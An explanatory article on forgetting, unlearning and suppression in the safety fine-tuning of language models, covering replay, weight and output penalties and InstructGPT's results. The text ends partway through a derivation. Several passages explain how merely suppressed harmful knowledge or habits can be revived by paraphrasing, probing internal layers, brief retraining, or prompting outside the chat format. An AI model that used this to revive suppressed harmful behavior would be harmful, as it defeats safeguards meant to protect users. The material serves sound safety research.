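# Preventing forgetting versus deliberate unlearning in the safety fine-tuning of language models

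## What forgetting, unlearning and suppression mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, they train the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen to shape its behavior. *Safety fine-tuning* is meant to stop unwanted behavior, such as abusing the user or helping with a crime. It uses demonstrations of good replies, or reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

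The second stage is necessary because predicting a web page is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Web pages include insults, falsehoods and working recipes for harmful things, and a good predictor must be able to continue all of them.

Both stages train the model by adjusting its weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, to lower a *loss*, which measures how badly the model's output fits the target. In pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Each training step adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

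One more quantity comes up constantly. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and after fine-tuning gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The divergence is about 0.37 with the old distribution as *p* and about 0.51 with the new one as *p*, so the order matters. Developers use this measure to track how far fine-tuning has moved a model's outputs from those of an earlier version, the *reference model*.

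### Forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when developers train a network on something new. The new training adjusts the weights to suit the new loss, which probably moves them away from values that suited the old one. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) trained simple networks on one dataset after another and found drastic losses after only a little new training. Researchers had at first expected the damage to be mild. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the effects of many small updates on earlier tasks would mostly cancel out.

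A network that forgets one task while learning another can learn both if the examples are interleaved, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. *Continual learning*, the study of how to train one model on a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones, grew up around this problem. Measures that reduce forgetting often make it harder for the network to learn anything new, which is known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. In safety fine-tuning, these measures can make it harder for the model to learn the safe behavior.

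A drop in a test score does not necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that such drops often reflect a decline in "task alignment" (roughly, the link between the model's stored knowledge and the task it is given) rather than lost knowledge.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on two sets of invented biographies, A and B. They then fine-tuned it on new biographies that overlapped only with B. The model's recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered even though no fact from A reappeared in training. Later, it eroded for good.

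They explain the collapse with a minimal memory model in which each fact has a key, a vector standing for its subject, and all keys share a common component of strength α. While the model learns the new facts, the internal state $h_a$ of every old fact moves, to a first approximation, as

$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient on the new facts. Since every old fact slides the same way, the facts keep their positions relative to one another, and what fails is the read-out. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse in a transformer trained on synthetic data. The slow erosion came from changes specific to each fact, and those accumulate. So even accidental forgetting can be a mere loss of access.

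### Unlearning, removal and suppression

In *unlearning*, developers deliberately train or edit a model to remove chosen knowledge or behavior while keeping the rest. They usually use a *forget set* of examples the model should unlearn and a *retain set* of examples on which its performance must not drop.

Unlearning also has an older, narrower sense. A procedure exactly unlearns a forget set *F*, a subset of the training data *D*, if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on *D* without *F*. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose reserving the term for this guarantee or an approximation to it, and calling refusal training, suppression and knowledge editing by their own names. Their distinction matters because a model that refuses every question about *F* can score perfectly on a test of non-disclosure while behaving very differently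 from a retrained model. But the narrow sense is hard to apply in safety work, because nobody can identify the exact subset of the web that made a model rude. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) therefore let unlearning cover both knowledge and behaviors, specified by a set of examples. This broader sense is more useful for safety fine-tuning, provided that it keeps the narrow sense's baseline of a model that never learned the knowledge or behavior.

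That baseline separates two outcomes that can look identical from outside. *Removal* leaves the behavior no easier to bring back than in a model that never learned it. *Suppression* stops the behavior from appearing but leaves the model able to resume it easily. Suppose a model that has never seen a set of facts needs $n_0$ training steps to learn them, and the treated model needs $n$. Removal requires $n \ge n_0$, while suppression means that $n$ is much smaller than $n_0$. Removal also has to hold against odd phrasings and deliberate attacks, because training is only one way to bring the behavior back. Many real cases will fall in between, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts a middle level, at which the knowledge is weaker but not gone, between behavioral suppression and true forgetting.

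Other researchers distinguish removal from suppression by what a method is meant to do. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, separate targeted removal of training data's effect on the weights from targeted suppression of content in the outputs, and count output filters as suppression. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods into removal-intended and suppression-intended, but concede that removal-intended methods may only suppress in practice. A method's intended purpose is therefore a weak guide to its effect, and a definition based on how easily the content returns has the advantage of being measurable.

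Ordinary outputs also don't show whether a fact has been removed or only suppressed. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B the birthplaces of invented people, making versions for which the answer was known in advance. One version kept all the facts. For another, Kaleem retrained the base model without 48 of the people. In the suppressed versions, unlearning could alter only the upper layers, so the facts stayed encoded in the layers below.

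The suppressed and never-taught models were nearly indistinguishable when asked about the 48 people. Their answers scored 0.52 to 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 means telling the models apart no better than chance. Readings from the internal layers, relearning and the raw probabilities did separate them. The never-taught GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, while the two suppressed versions gave it −28 and −46. Suppression had pushed the correct city below the other cities, which ignorance of a person's birthplace would not explain.

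According to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), one reason outputs are misleading is that small weight changes near the output layer can ruin a model's task scores while leaving its internal features intact.

### French, dangerous facts and insults

Developers want language models to keep abilities such as translating French, but fine-tuning can weaken them. French-to-English translation got worse when Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. A lower translation score is forgetting. It would amount to removal only if teaching the model French again took as much training as teaching a model that had never seen any French, which seems unlikely after a modest drop. More likely, the model retains the ability but has impaired access to it. This is better for an ability developers want to keep, because a little training should restore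 it.

The same situation is a problem when the facts concern a dangerous subject, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. Fine-tuning a model to decline such questions changes its replies but may leave the facts in the model. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearning in principle removes the influence of the forget data, whereas safety training only teaches the model to refuse. A change would count as removal only if the facts could not be recovered by paraphrasing the question, inspecting the model's internal layers, or briefly retraining it.

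Even true removal might not make the model safe. Bogen and colleagues note that developers can delete a particular virology paper from the training data, but not the general patterns that a model has learned from thousands of other documents. Barez and colleagues add that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by recombining harmless knowledge. Removal, as defined above, only makes a model match one that was never taught the material, so if the never-taught model could work out the answer, a perfectly cleaned one could too.

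Answering insults with insults, by contrast, is a tendency, which concerns what the model does with what it knows. A model can lose this tendency and still know what insults are. It should keep that knowledge, since it needs to recognize insults to moderate a forum or translate a novel. The right comparison is therefore with a model that knows what an insult is but never acquired the habit of returning one.

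Unlearned knowledge and unlearned tendencies need different tests. A test for knowledge should check whether any method can extract the facts. A test for a tendency, such as insulting people back, should measure how often the model does it across many kinds of provocation, and how much pressure or retraining it takes to revive the habit, compared with producing it in a model that never had it. Quizzing the model about insults doesn't measure this tendency, and a single insult produced on request is weak evidence of it. InstructGPT shows that a model can be less toxic in one setting and still be able to produce toxic text. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxicity.

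There is some evidence that the difference also exists inside the network. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, worked with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they reused for toxicity a training objective designed to unlearn hazardous knowledge, toxic output fell by only 2 to 3%. An objective aimed at toxicity-related directions in several separate layers cut it by 6 to 24%. The comparison involves particular objectives and one family of toxicity tests, so it doesn't establish a general law about tendencies. It does make it risky to assume that a method proven on facts will work on habits. (Skills such as programming fit neither category well. They don't reduce to a list of facts, and they aren't habits either.)

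### The suspected conflict

Researchers designed the methods against forgetting to preserve abilities like French. The worry that these methods might also preserve behavior like the insults goes back at least to Ouyang and colleagues, who used a *pretraining mix*, adding pretraining text to the later training to limit the loss of abilities. In one sentence of their list of open questions, they warned that this "may make certain undesirable behaviors more likely for some tasks" if the pretraining data contains those behaviors. They suggested filtering toxic content out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions to it.

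In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that a model in a high-stakes role should know little more than the role requires, and that fine-tuning mostly hides the excess knowledge from pretraining rather than removing it. Developers could try to remove it actively, by choosing specific things for the model to unlearn, or passively, by letting the model forget whatever lies outside its intended use. Forgetting is useful in the passive approach, but Casper observed that the machine-learning literature had treated it as a flaw. He suggested that some continual-learning methods might be reversed, so that a method that normally penalizes changes to certain weights would reward them.

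This was a suggestion rather than a worked-out method. A reward for moving away from the old weights has no natural stopping point, and it would wreck the model's French along with its insults unless something else preserved the French.

The warning and the agenda point to the same underlying argument. Write the quantity that fine-tuning minimizes as

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)+\lambda P(\theta)$$

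where θ stands for the weights, $L_{\text{safety}}$ is the loss on the safety training, *P* is a cost for departing from the past, and λ sets how much that cost weighs. The argument then has four premises.

1. Methods against forgetting select what to protect by old data, old weights or old outputs, not by whether anyone wants it. *Replay* trains again on old examples, and *regularization penalties* hold the weights or the outputs near their earlier values. Nothing in *P* need represent desirability. A standard method whose protection did depend on a judgment of what is worth keeping would refute the premise, and filtering the replayed text is a step towards one.

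2. Unwanted behavior is among what these methods select, or shares weights with it. To refute this, someone would have to show that the replayed data carries no trace of the behavior, and that the weights and outputs under protection can stay put while the behavior changes.

3. Protection therefore weakens the training meant to remove the behavior. The "therefore" is doing a lot of work. The safety loss might simply win wherever it pulls against *P*, or the two might hardly ever pull against each other, for instance if *P* covers only prompts on which the model behaves well anyway. An experiment could refute this premise by raising λ, or the share of old data, with the safety training unchanged, and finding that the unwanted behavior falls just as far and is just as hard to revive.

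4. What is only suppressed can return. Taken by itself this is nearly true by definition. The empirical claim underneath is that safety fine-tuning, as developers practice it, suppresses more than it removes. Safety-trained models that took as long to regain a behavior as models that never had it would refute that claim.

Safety fine-tuning might only suppress unwanted behavior, leaving it easy to revive, whether or not developers add replay or a penalty to prevent forgetting. In that case, the protection against forgetting would not be the cause. To test whether it is, researchers can compare two copies of one model that go through the same safety training, one with the protection and one without.

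## Replaying old training data during safety fine-tuning

Replay, which mixes some old training examples into the new training data, is the simplest way to prevent forgetting. In safety fine-tuning, those examples often come from the pretraining text, which includes insults. Whether the model retains the insults as a result depends largely on how the replay is done.

### How old examples enter the training

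In stored replay, developers save some of the original examples and use them again. Web text is so plentiful that they hardly need to save any, because they can draw fresh samples from the same source. Kotha and Liang (2026) call this "distributional replay" in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. A pretraining mix can use either saved examples or fresh samples. People who fine-tune somebody else's model often have no access to its pretraining text, but they can use *generative replay* instead. They freeze a copy of the model before the new training begins, sample text from it, and treat that text as the old data.

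Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tried generative replay on a tiny transformer that learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1000. Without replay, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. When the model also trained on examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself, the forgetting disappeared.

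The next choice is how much the old examples should count. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pick each training example at random, taking an old one with probability *p* and a new one otherwise. On average, the training then minimizes

$$L_{\text{mix}}=(1-p)\,L_{\text{new}}+p\,L_{\text{old}}$$

Marek and colleagues instead add the old loss to the new one with a weight, as $L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{old}}$. This has the same optimum as training on a mix with a fraction *p* of old data when λ = *p*/(1−*p*), so a weight of 0.25 corresponds to a mix with 20% old data. In both methods, the weight on the old data sets how much the loss on the new data can rise in exchange for a given drop in the loss on the old.

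Developers also have to choose which loss to use on the old text. They can train the model to predict the text, as in pretraining, or penalize the KL divergence between its predictions on that text and those of the reference model. On text that the reference model wrote, the two losses push the weights in the same direction on average, but on other text their effects can be very different. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they used data from another model, OLMo 3, as a substitute. With the KL loss, replaying this data almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. With next-token prediction, it caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model then had to learn an unfamiliar body of text as well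 as Verilog.

### InstructGPT with and without the mix

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT both with and without a pretraining mix, which makes it an early test of what replay preserves in a large model. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations, they continued with reinforcement learning, which adjusted the model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

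Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the model in training. In the first expectation, *x* is a customer's prompt and *y* is the model's reply.

- The reward *r* comes from a separate model that predicts which replies human labelers would prefer.
- The term with β is a KL penalty. It lowers the score when the model drifts from $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, the version that had learned only from demonstrations. They set β to 0.02.
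- The term with γ is the pretraining mix. It raises the score when the model gives a high probability to random samples of GPT-3's pretraining text. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every reply in the reinforcement learning, or about two million in all.

They added the last term to reduce what they called an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on standard tests that came with the training. They worried that it would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models. Without the mix, the largest model scored 24.2 on translating French into English, down from GPT-3's 38.9. With the mix, it scored 34.3. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, the scores were 64.3 for GPT-3, 43.7 without the mix and 59.9 with it. Scores on DROP, which requires some arithmetic on a passage, recovered much less when the prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5,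 compared with 13.1 without the mix and 15.2 with it. Labelers liked the model's replies about equally with and without the mix.

Increasing the KL penalty did not work as a substitute for replaying pretraining data. On the model with 1.3 billion parameters, raising the KL coefficient β to 2.0, a hundred times the default, did not restore performance on DROP and SQuADv2, and it substantially lowered the reward. Setting the pretraining coefficient γ to 20 or more restored performance on both. This is probably because the penalty applies only to replies to customers' prompts, while the pretraining text covers a far wider range of situations.

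The mix also restored things nobody had asked for. The table gives Ouyang and colleagues' results for models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, in that order.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning, no mix | Reinforcement learning with mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no special instruction (lower is better) | 0.228 / 0.229 / 0.231 | 0.213 / 0.214 / 0.228 | 0.228 / 0.227 / 0.234 |
| Winogender (higher is less biased) | 0.750 / 0.721 / 0.735 | 0.698 / 0.587 / 0.618 | 0.760 / 0.719 / 0.737 |
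| CrowS-Pairs (higher is less biased) | 0.448 / 0.430 / 0.410 | 0.355 / 0.361 / 0.326 | 0.448 / 0.434 / 0.413 |
| TruthfulQA, share of true answers | 0.312 / 0.220 / 0.284 | 0.546 / 0.586 / 0.755 | 0.297 / 0.476 / 0.712 |

For the two smaller models, reinforcement learning alone lowered toxicity a little, but adding replayed old training data returned it to GPT-3's level. For the largest model, reinforcement learning alone barely lowered toxicity. When the prompt asked for respectful text, this pattern disappeared, and the models trained with replay were less toxic than those trained without it at two of the three sizes.

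The mix helped on the bias tests. These tests measure how evenly a model divides its probability between paired sentences, such as one that calls a mechanic "he" and one that says "she". A perfectly even split scores 1. Reinforcement learning alone made the split less even, and the mix returned all six scores to within 0.01 of GPT-3's. This supports the premise that methods against forgetting preserve old behavior whether or not it is desirable, since the mix brought back GPT-3's toxicity, its relative evenness between "he" and "she", and much of its French.

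The truthfulness results are more worrying. TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to elicit common human falsehoods, which are plentiful on the web. The mix eliminated the smallest model's gain in true answers, while the largest model kept about nine tenths of its gain. But when the prompt also included an instruction to say "I have no comment" unless certain, the largest model gave true answers 94% of the time without the mix and only 61% with it.

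These results are an imperfect test of safety training. The differences in toxicity are tiny and reported without error bars. Labelers were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so the reward did little to discourage toxic text. Both versions also started from a supervised model whose training had already included 10% pretraining data, so the comparison measures only the effect of later replay.

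### A floor under the bad reply

A small calculation shows how replay could keep an unwanted behavior alive. Take one prompt with two possible replies, a good one and a bad one, and let *q* be the probability that the model gives the bad one. Suppose the bad reply never appears in the safety data, while in the replay data, which has a weight of 0.25, it follows this prompt 4% of the time. The loss is then

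$$L(q)=-\log(1-q)+0.25\,\bigl[-0.04\log q-0.96\log(1-q)\bigr]$$

which simplifies to $-1.24\log(1-q)-0.01\log q$. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

$$\frac{1.24}{1-q}=\frac{0.01}{q}\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{0.25\times0.04}{1.25}=0.008$$

The loss is lowest when the model gives the bad reply 0.8% of the time, so more training on the same mixture won't push the rate any lower. Safety training still cuts the rate to a fifth of the original 4%, but over a million such prompts the model would give about 8,000 bad replies. In general, the lowest rate this training can reach is the share of old data in the mix multiplied by the rate of the bad reply in that data. With 1% old data this floor would be 0.04%, and with half old data it would be 2%.

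Replay with a KL loss has the same floor if the reference model gives the bad reply 4% of the time. With an objective like InstructGPT's, a strong enough reward could push the rate well below 0.8%, but never to zero, because the logarithm in the pretraining term falls without limit as a replayed text's probability approaches zero.

All of this assumes that the same prompt occurs in both kinds of data, which is often false. Safety demonstrations for a chat model usually come in a chat format, with special markers around each turn, while replayed web pages are plain text. A model can use that difference to minimize both losses, by giving no bad replies in chat, where the floor is then zero, and keeping the old 4% rate in text that looks like a web page.

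That is an inference from the form of the losses, but two findings fit it. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the start-of-text token. Despite its instruction tuning, the model wrote text that resembled pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. So a chat model can keep its web-text behavior alongside its chat behavior, at least for harmless text. InstructGPT was also as toxic as GPT-3 on bare sentence fragments, which look like web text, but not consistently so on prompts that began with an instruction to be respectful.

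If the inference is right, replay does less damage in ordinary conversations than the calculation suggests, and a safety test that uses only the chat format would miss most of the old behavior that remains. That behavior could appear when somebody pastes in half of an angry forum thread for the model to continue, or runs the model without its chat markers. But the separation between chat and other text is unlikely to be perfect. The model uses the same weights for both, so some of the old habit may carry over into chat and some of the new restraint into other text.

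### How much replay developers need

The floor rises with the share of old data, so it matters how much replay is needed to prevent forgetting. Recent estimates of the share needed range from 1% to well over half.

The low figure comes from Bethune and colleagues at Apple, who pretrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, such as emails, legal documents and mathematics. They varied the share of pretraining data between zero and 5%. As little as 1% largely prevented the model's loss on pretraining text from rising, and it had little effect on how well the model learned the new material. They fitted their results with the formula

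$$L_{\text{pt}}=L_{\text{pt}}^{0}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bp)\,N\bigr)^{\alpha}}+E$$

where $L_{\text{pt}}^{0}$ and $L_{\text{pt}}$ are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning, *D* is the amount of new data, *N* is the number of parameters and *p* is the share of old data. The other letters are constants that depend on the new material. The constant *B* explains why so little replay goes so far. For computer code it is about 1,500, so 1% of old data reduces forgetting as much as making the model 16 times larger would. The middle term, which grows with the amount of new data, shrinks more than fivefold. For Wikipedia articles, which already resemble the pretraining text, it only halves.

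Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, found that a far higher proportion of old data worked best. They trained OLMo-2 7B, an open model, on mixtures of mathematics and its original web data. Mathematics scores were highest with little web data and large training steps, but general knowledge suffered under those settings. The best balance in their experiment was about 60% web data. OLMo-2's developers had used roughly 50% in *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

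The two results are compatible because the teams measured different things. Bethune and colleagues used at most 30 million tokens of new text, stopped when the model began to overfit it, and tracked average loss on web text. Kalra and colleagues trained on a billion tokens and looked for the best compromise between two test scores. Safety fine-tuning sets tend to be small, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. On the hypothetical prompt above, the two figures would give floors of 0.04% and 2.4%. However, neither team trained models to be safe, and average loss on web text may reveal little about rare behaviors.

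Marek and colleagues found that replay cannot prevent a trade-off when a model has no spare capacity. They pretrained a model of 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it could not learn Spanish without losing English, whatever weight they gave the old data. When they pretrained the same model on only 20 tokens per parameter, it learned Spanish and kept its English. If safety training works the same way, the trade-off should be greatest in small models pretrained on enormous amounts of text. InstructGPT's smallest model lost all its gain in true answers, which is at least consistent with that.

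Replay may even help safety training. In 150-million-parameter models, Kotha and Liang found that mixing in generic web text during fine-tuning improved performance on the new task by as much as training on 1.87 times as many new examples would have. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, replay raised accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5% and on questions in Basque by 2%. The benefit was greatest when the new material was rare in pretraining, as polite refusals presumably are. These results count against the premise that preserving old abilities must weaken new ones. But the benefit may not carry over to safety training, because web text contains the insults that safety training is meant to stop, whereas it doesn't contradict Basque or mathematics.

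Introducing the new material earlier also reduces the need for replay. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), models that saw a small amount of specialist text during pretraining forgot less general knowledge when they later trained on more of it, because they had less left to learn. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that saw some music data in pretraining retained it better through later training on chemistry, even when they had been no better at music before the chemistry training. If habits persist in the same way, a model would retain the insults it saw in pretraining better than the manners it learned afterwards.

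It is unclear how many developers replay pretraining text during safety fine-tuning. Kalra and colleagues call replay the most widely adopted strategy against forgetting, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends mixing 5 to 10% of pretraining data into supervised fine-tuning. But according to Kotha and Liang, developers rarely do this because they don't expect it to help with the new task. When developers don't use replay, it can't be the reason the unwanted behavior persists.

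### Filtering the replayed text

Developers can leave the bad parts out of the data they replay, and some already choose it carefully. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an open-weight model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. During the model's reinforcement learning, Moonshot added a loss much like InstructGPT's pretraining term, but computed it on hand-selected, high-quality samples instead of random web text. This is a partial exception to the premise that methods against forgetting protect what a model has learned whether or not anyone wants it kept, because people chose which examples were worth keeping, though they may have judged quality more than safety.

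Filtering is also far more practical for replay than for pretraining, since there is much less to check. In one run by Bethune and colleagues, 1% replay came to about 600,000 tokens, roughly the length of a few long novels, and a team could read all of it. But a team can't shrink the pool indefinitely. When long fine-tuning runs repeated the same few old examples many times, the model overfitted them and forgot more of everything else.

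For larger amounts, developers need automatic filters. Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering the mix and cited the method of Helen Ngo and colleagues, who removed documents after which a language model assigned high probability to certain offensive phrases. On the hypothetical prompt, a filter that caught nine bad replies in ten would lower the floor from 0.8% to about 0.08%. But Ouyang and colleagues also point to earlier findings that making a model less toxic can make it worse at modeling text from under-represented groups. A filter might also remove novels and moderation guidelines that help a model learn what an insult is.

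A more basic limit is that some unwanted behavior isn't visible in any single document. For example, a model can learn a gender bias from how often mechanics are men across millions of sentences. A filter that examines one document at a time would pass all of them, because no single sentence is objectionable. The filter could also miss a habit of flattering people or of treating one side of a dispute more gently. Developers could instead rebalance the whole mix, but only for patterns they have thought to measure.

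How much filtering helps also depends on the loss. Next-token prediction trains the model towards what the filtered text contains, while a KL loss on the same text trains it to match all of the reference model's next-token probabilities. If the reference model gave an insult a 4% chance at some point in a polite document, the KL loss would preserve that 4%, although the insult appears nowhere in the data. Filtering therefore does less to clean up KL replay, which prevented forgetting better than next-token replay in the experiments by Marek and colleagues. To fix that, developers would have to change the reference model as well as the text.

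## Penalties that keep a model close to its earlier self

Developers can use a regularization penalty instead of replaying old text. The penalty compares the model in training with a copy from before safety training. What it protects depends on whether it applies to the weights or to the outputs.

### Penalties on the weights

The simplest version is the squared distance from the old weights:

$$P(\theta)=\frac12\sum_i\bigl(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2$$

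This treats all weights alike. Moving a weight that French depends on costs no more than moving one the model barely uses, so a strong penalty slows all learning and a weak one lets the French decay. *Elastic weight consolidation*, a method from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), gives each weight its own importance $F_i$:

$$P(\theta)=\frac12\sum_i F_i\bigl(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2,\qquad F_i=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{old}}}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p(y\mid x,\theta^{\text{old}})\right)^2\right]$$

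Each importance $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of a matrix called the *Fisher information*. To estimate it, developers compute how fast the log-probability of an old example's answer changes as weight *i* changes, square that rate, and average the squares over many old examples. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 examples gave a stable estimate for image classifiers.

The penalty has a Bayesian justification. Training on the old task makes some settings of the weights more plausible than others, and the ideal penalty would be the negative logarithm of that plausibility. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so the method approximates the plausibility with a bell curve centered on the old weights, narrow for weights with a large $F_i$ and wide for the others. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which gives the formula above.

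The old examples therefore determine what the penalty protects. If they include angry forum threads, the weights that help predict the next insult get high importance scores. Developers can compute the scores on clean text instead, much as they can filter replayed data. But this doesn't help when the same weight supports both a wanted ability and an unwanted behavior.

Suppose such a weight has an old value of 0, and the safety loss is ½(θ − 1)², which has a curvature of 1 and is lowest at θ = 1. With *k* = λ*F* as the strength of the penalty on this weight, the total loss is

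$$\frac12(\theta-1)^2+\frac{k}{2}\theta^2,\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad \theta=\frac{1}{1+k}$$

A strength of 0.1 lets the weight reach 0.91, while a strength of 4 stops it at 0.2. If the model's French depends heavily on the weight, the strength could be 4 even though the old examples contained no insults. The penalty would then limit the safety training to protect the model's French.

Because real networks have many weights, safety training can often change behavior while leaving the protected weights nearly unchanged. Suppose the safety loss depends on the sum of two weights, as ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)², with a penalty strength of 4 on the first and 0.1 on the second. At the minimum, θ₁ is about 0.02 and θ₂ about 0.89. Their sum is 0.91, so the model behaves almost as the safety data require, though the protected weight has hardly moved. If later training pushed θ₂ back to 0, most of the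 old behavior would return. In this toy case, the penalty barely weakens the safety training as measured by outputs, but it makes the result closer to suppression of the old behavior than to a change in the protected weight.

### Choosing which layers to train

Developers can also freeze some layers, which amounts to an infinitely strong penalty on changing their weights. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, varied how much of an image classifier they trained, from only the last of its eight blocks of layers to all eight. They tested five continual-learning methods on five image datasets, each with eleven orderings of the tasks. Training more blocks usually, but not always, went with larger updates and more forgetting. The ranking of the methods also changed with the number of blocks trained, so the best method for training only the last layers may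 not be the best for training the whole network.

These results are weak evidence about language models. The classifier started from random weights, so its frozen blocks contained no earlier learning to protect. Iordache and colleagues also did not adjust the training settings for each depth or test whether the network had lost anything unwanted. Kaleem's experiment is more relevant because the invented birthplaces stayed encoded in the layers that unlearning could not alter. Freezing a language model's lower layers probably preserves its French partly for the same reason it would preserve such facts.

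### Penalties on the outputs

*Distillation* trains one model to match another's output probabilities. As a penalty against forgetting, it takes the form

$$P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the reference model and *D* is a set of prompts. The weights can move freely as long as the outputs on those prompts stay put. This is closely related to elastic weight consolidation. For small changes, the KL divergence on the old data is roughly ½ Δᵀ*F*Δ, where Δ is the change in the weights and *F* is the full Fisher matrix, and elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal.

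The prompts used to compute this penalty determine what it protects. *Learning without Forgetting*, one of the methods that Iordache and colleagues tested, uses the new task's inputs, so developers don't have to store old data. In safety training, this would be counterproductive because the new inputs would include provocations, which the reference model may answer with insults, and the penalty would then work against the demonstrations. The reference model translates French sentences, so a penalty computed on them need not conflict with the loss on the demonstrations unless the two pull shared weights in different directions. The KL replay in the experiments by Marek and colleagues is the same penalty applied to pretraining text.

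A newer method changes the reference model instead. In self-distillation fine-tuning, which Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compare with ordinary fine-tuning, the reference is a slowly updated copy of the model with a good demonstration $y^*$ in its prompt. The model in training writes a reply $\hat y$ without seeing the demonstration, and the loss compares the two at every token:

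$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\bar\theta$ stands for the copy's weights. A copy shown a polite reply to an insult is presumably less likely to produce a rude reply, so it could serve as a reference that differs from the old model where the demonstration is relevant and resembles it elsewhere. This is a conjecture, since Joshi and colleagues trained on science questions, tool use and bar-exam questions, none of which involve unlearning a habit.

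### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers usually penalize the divergence in the other direction, with the new model first. For a given prompt, the model's training maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *r* is the reward for a reply and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible model has an exact formula. Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms gives

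$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]=-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$$

with

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

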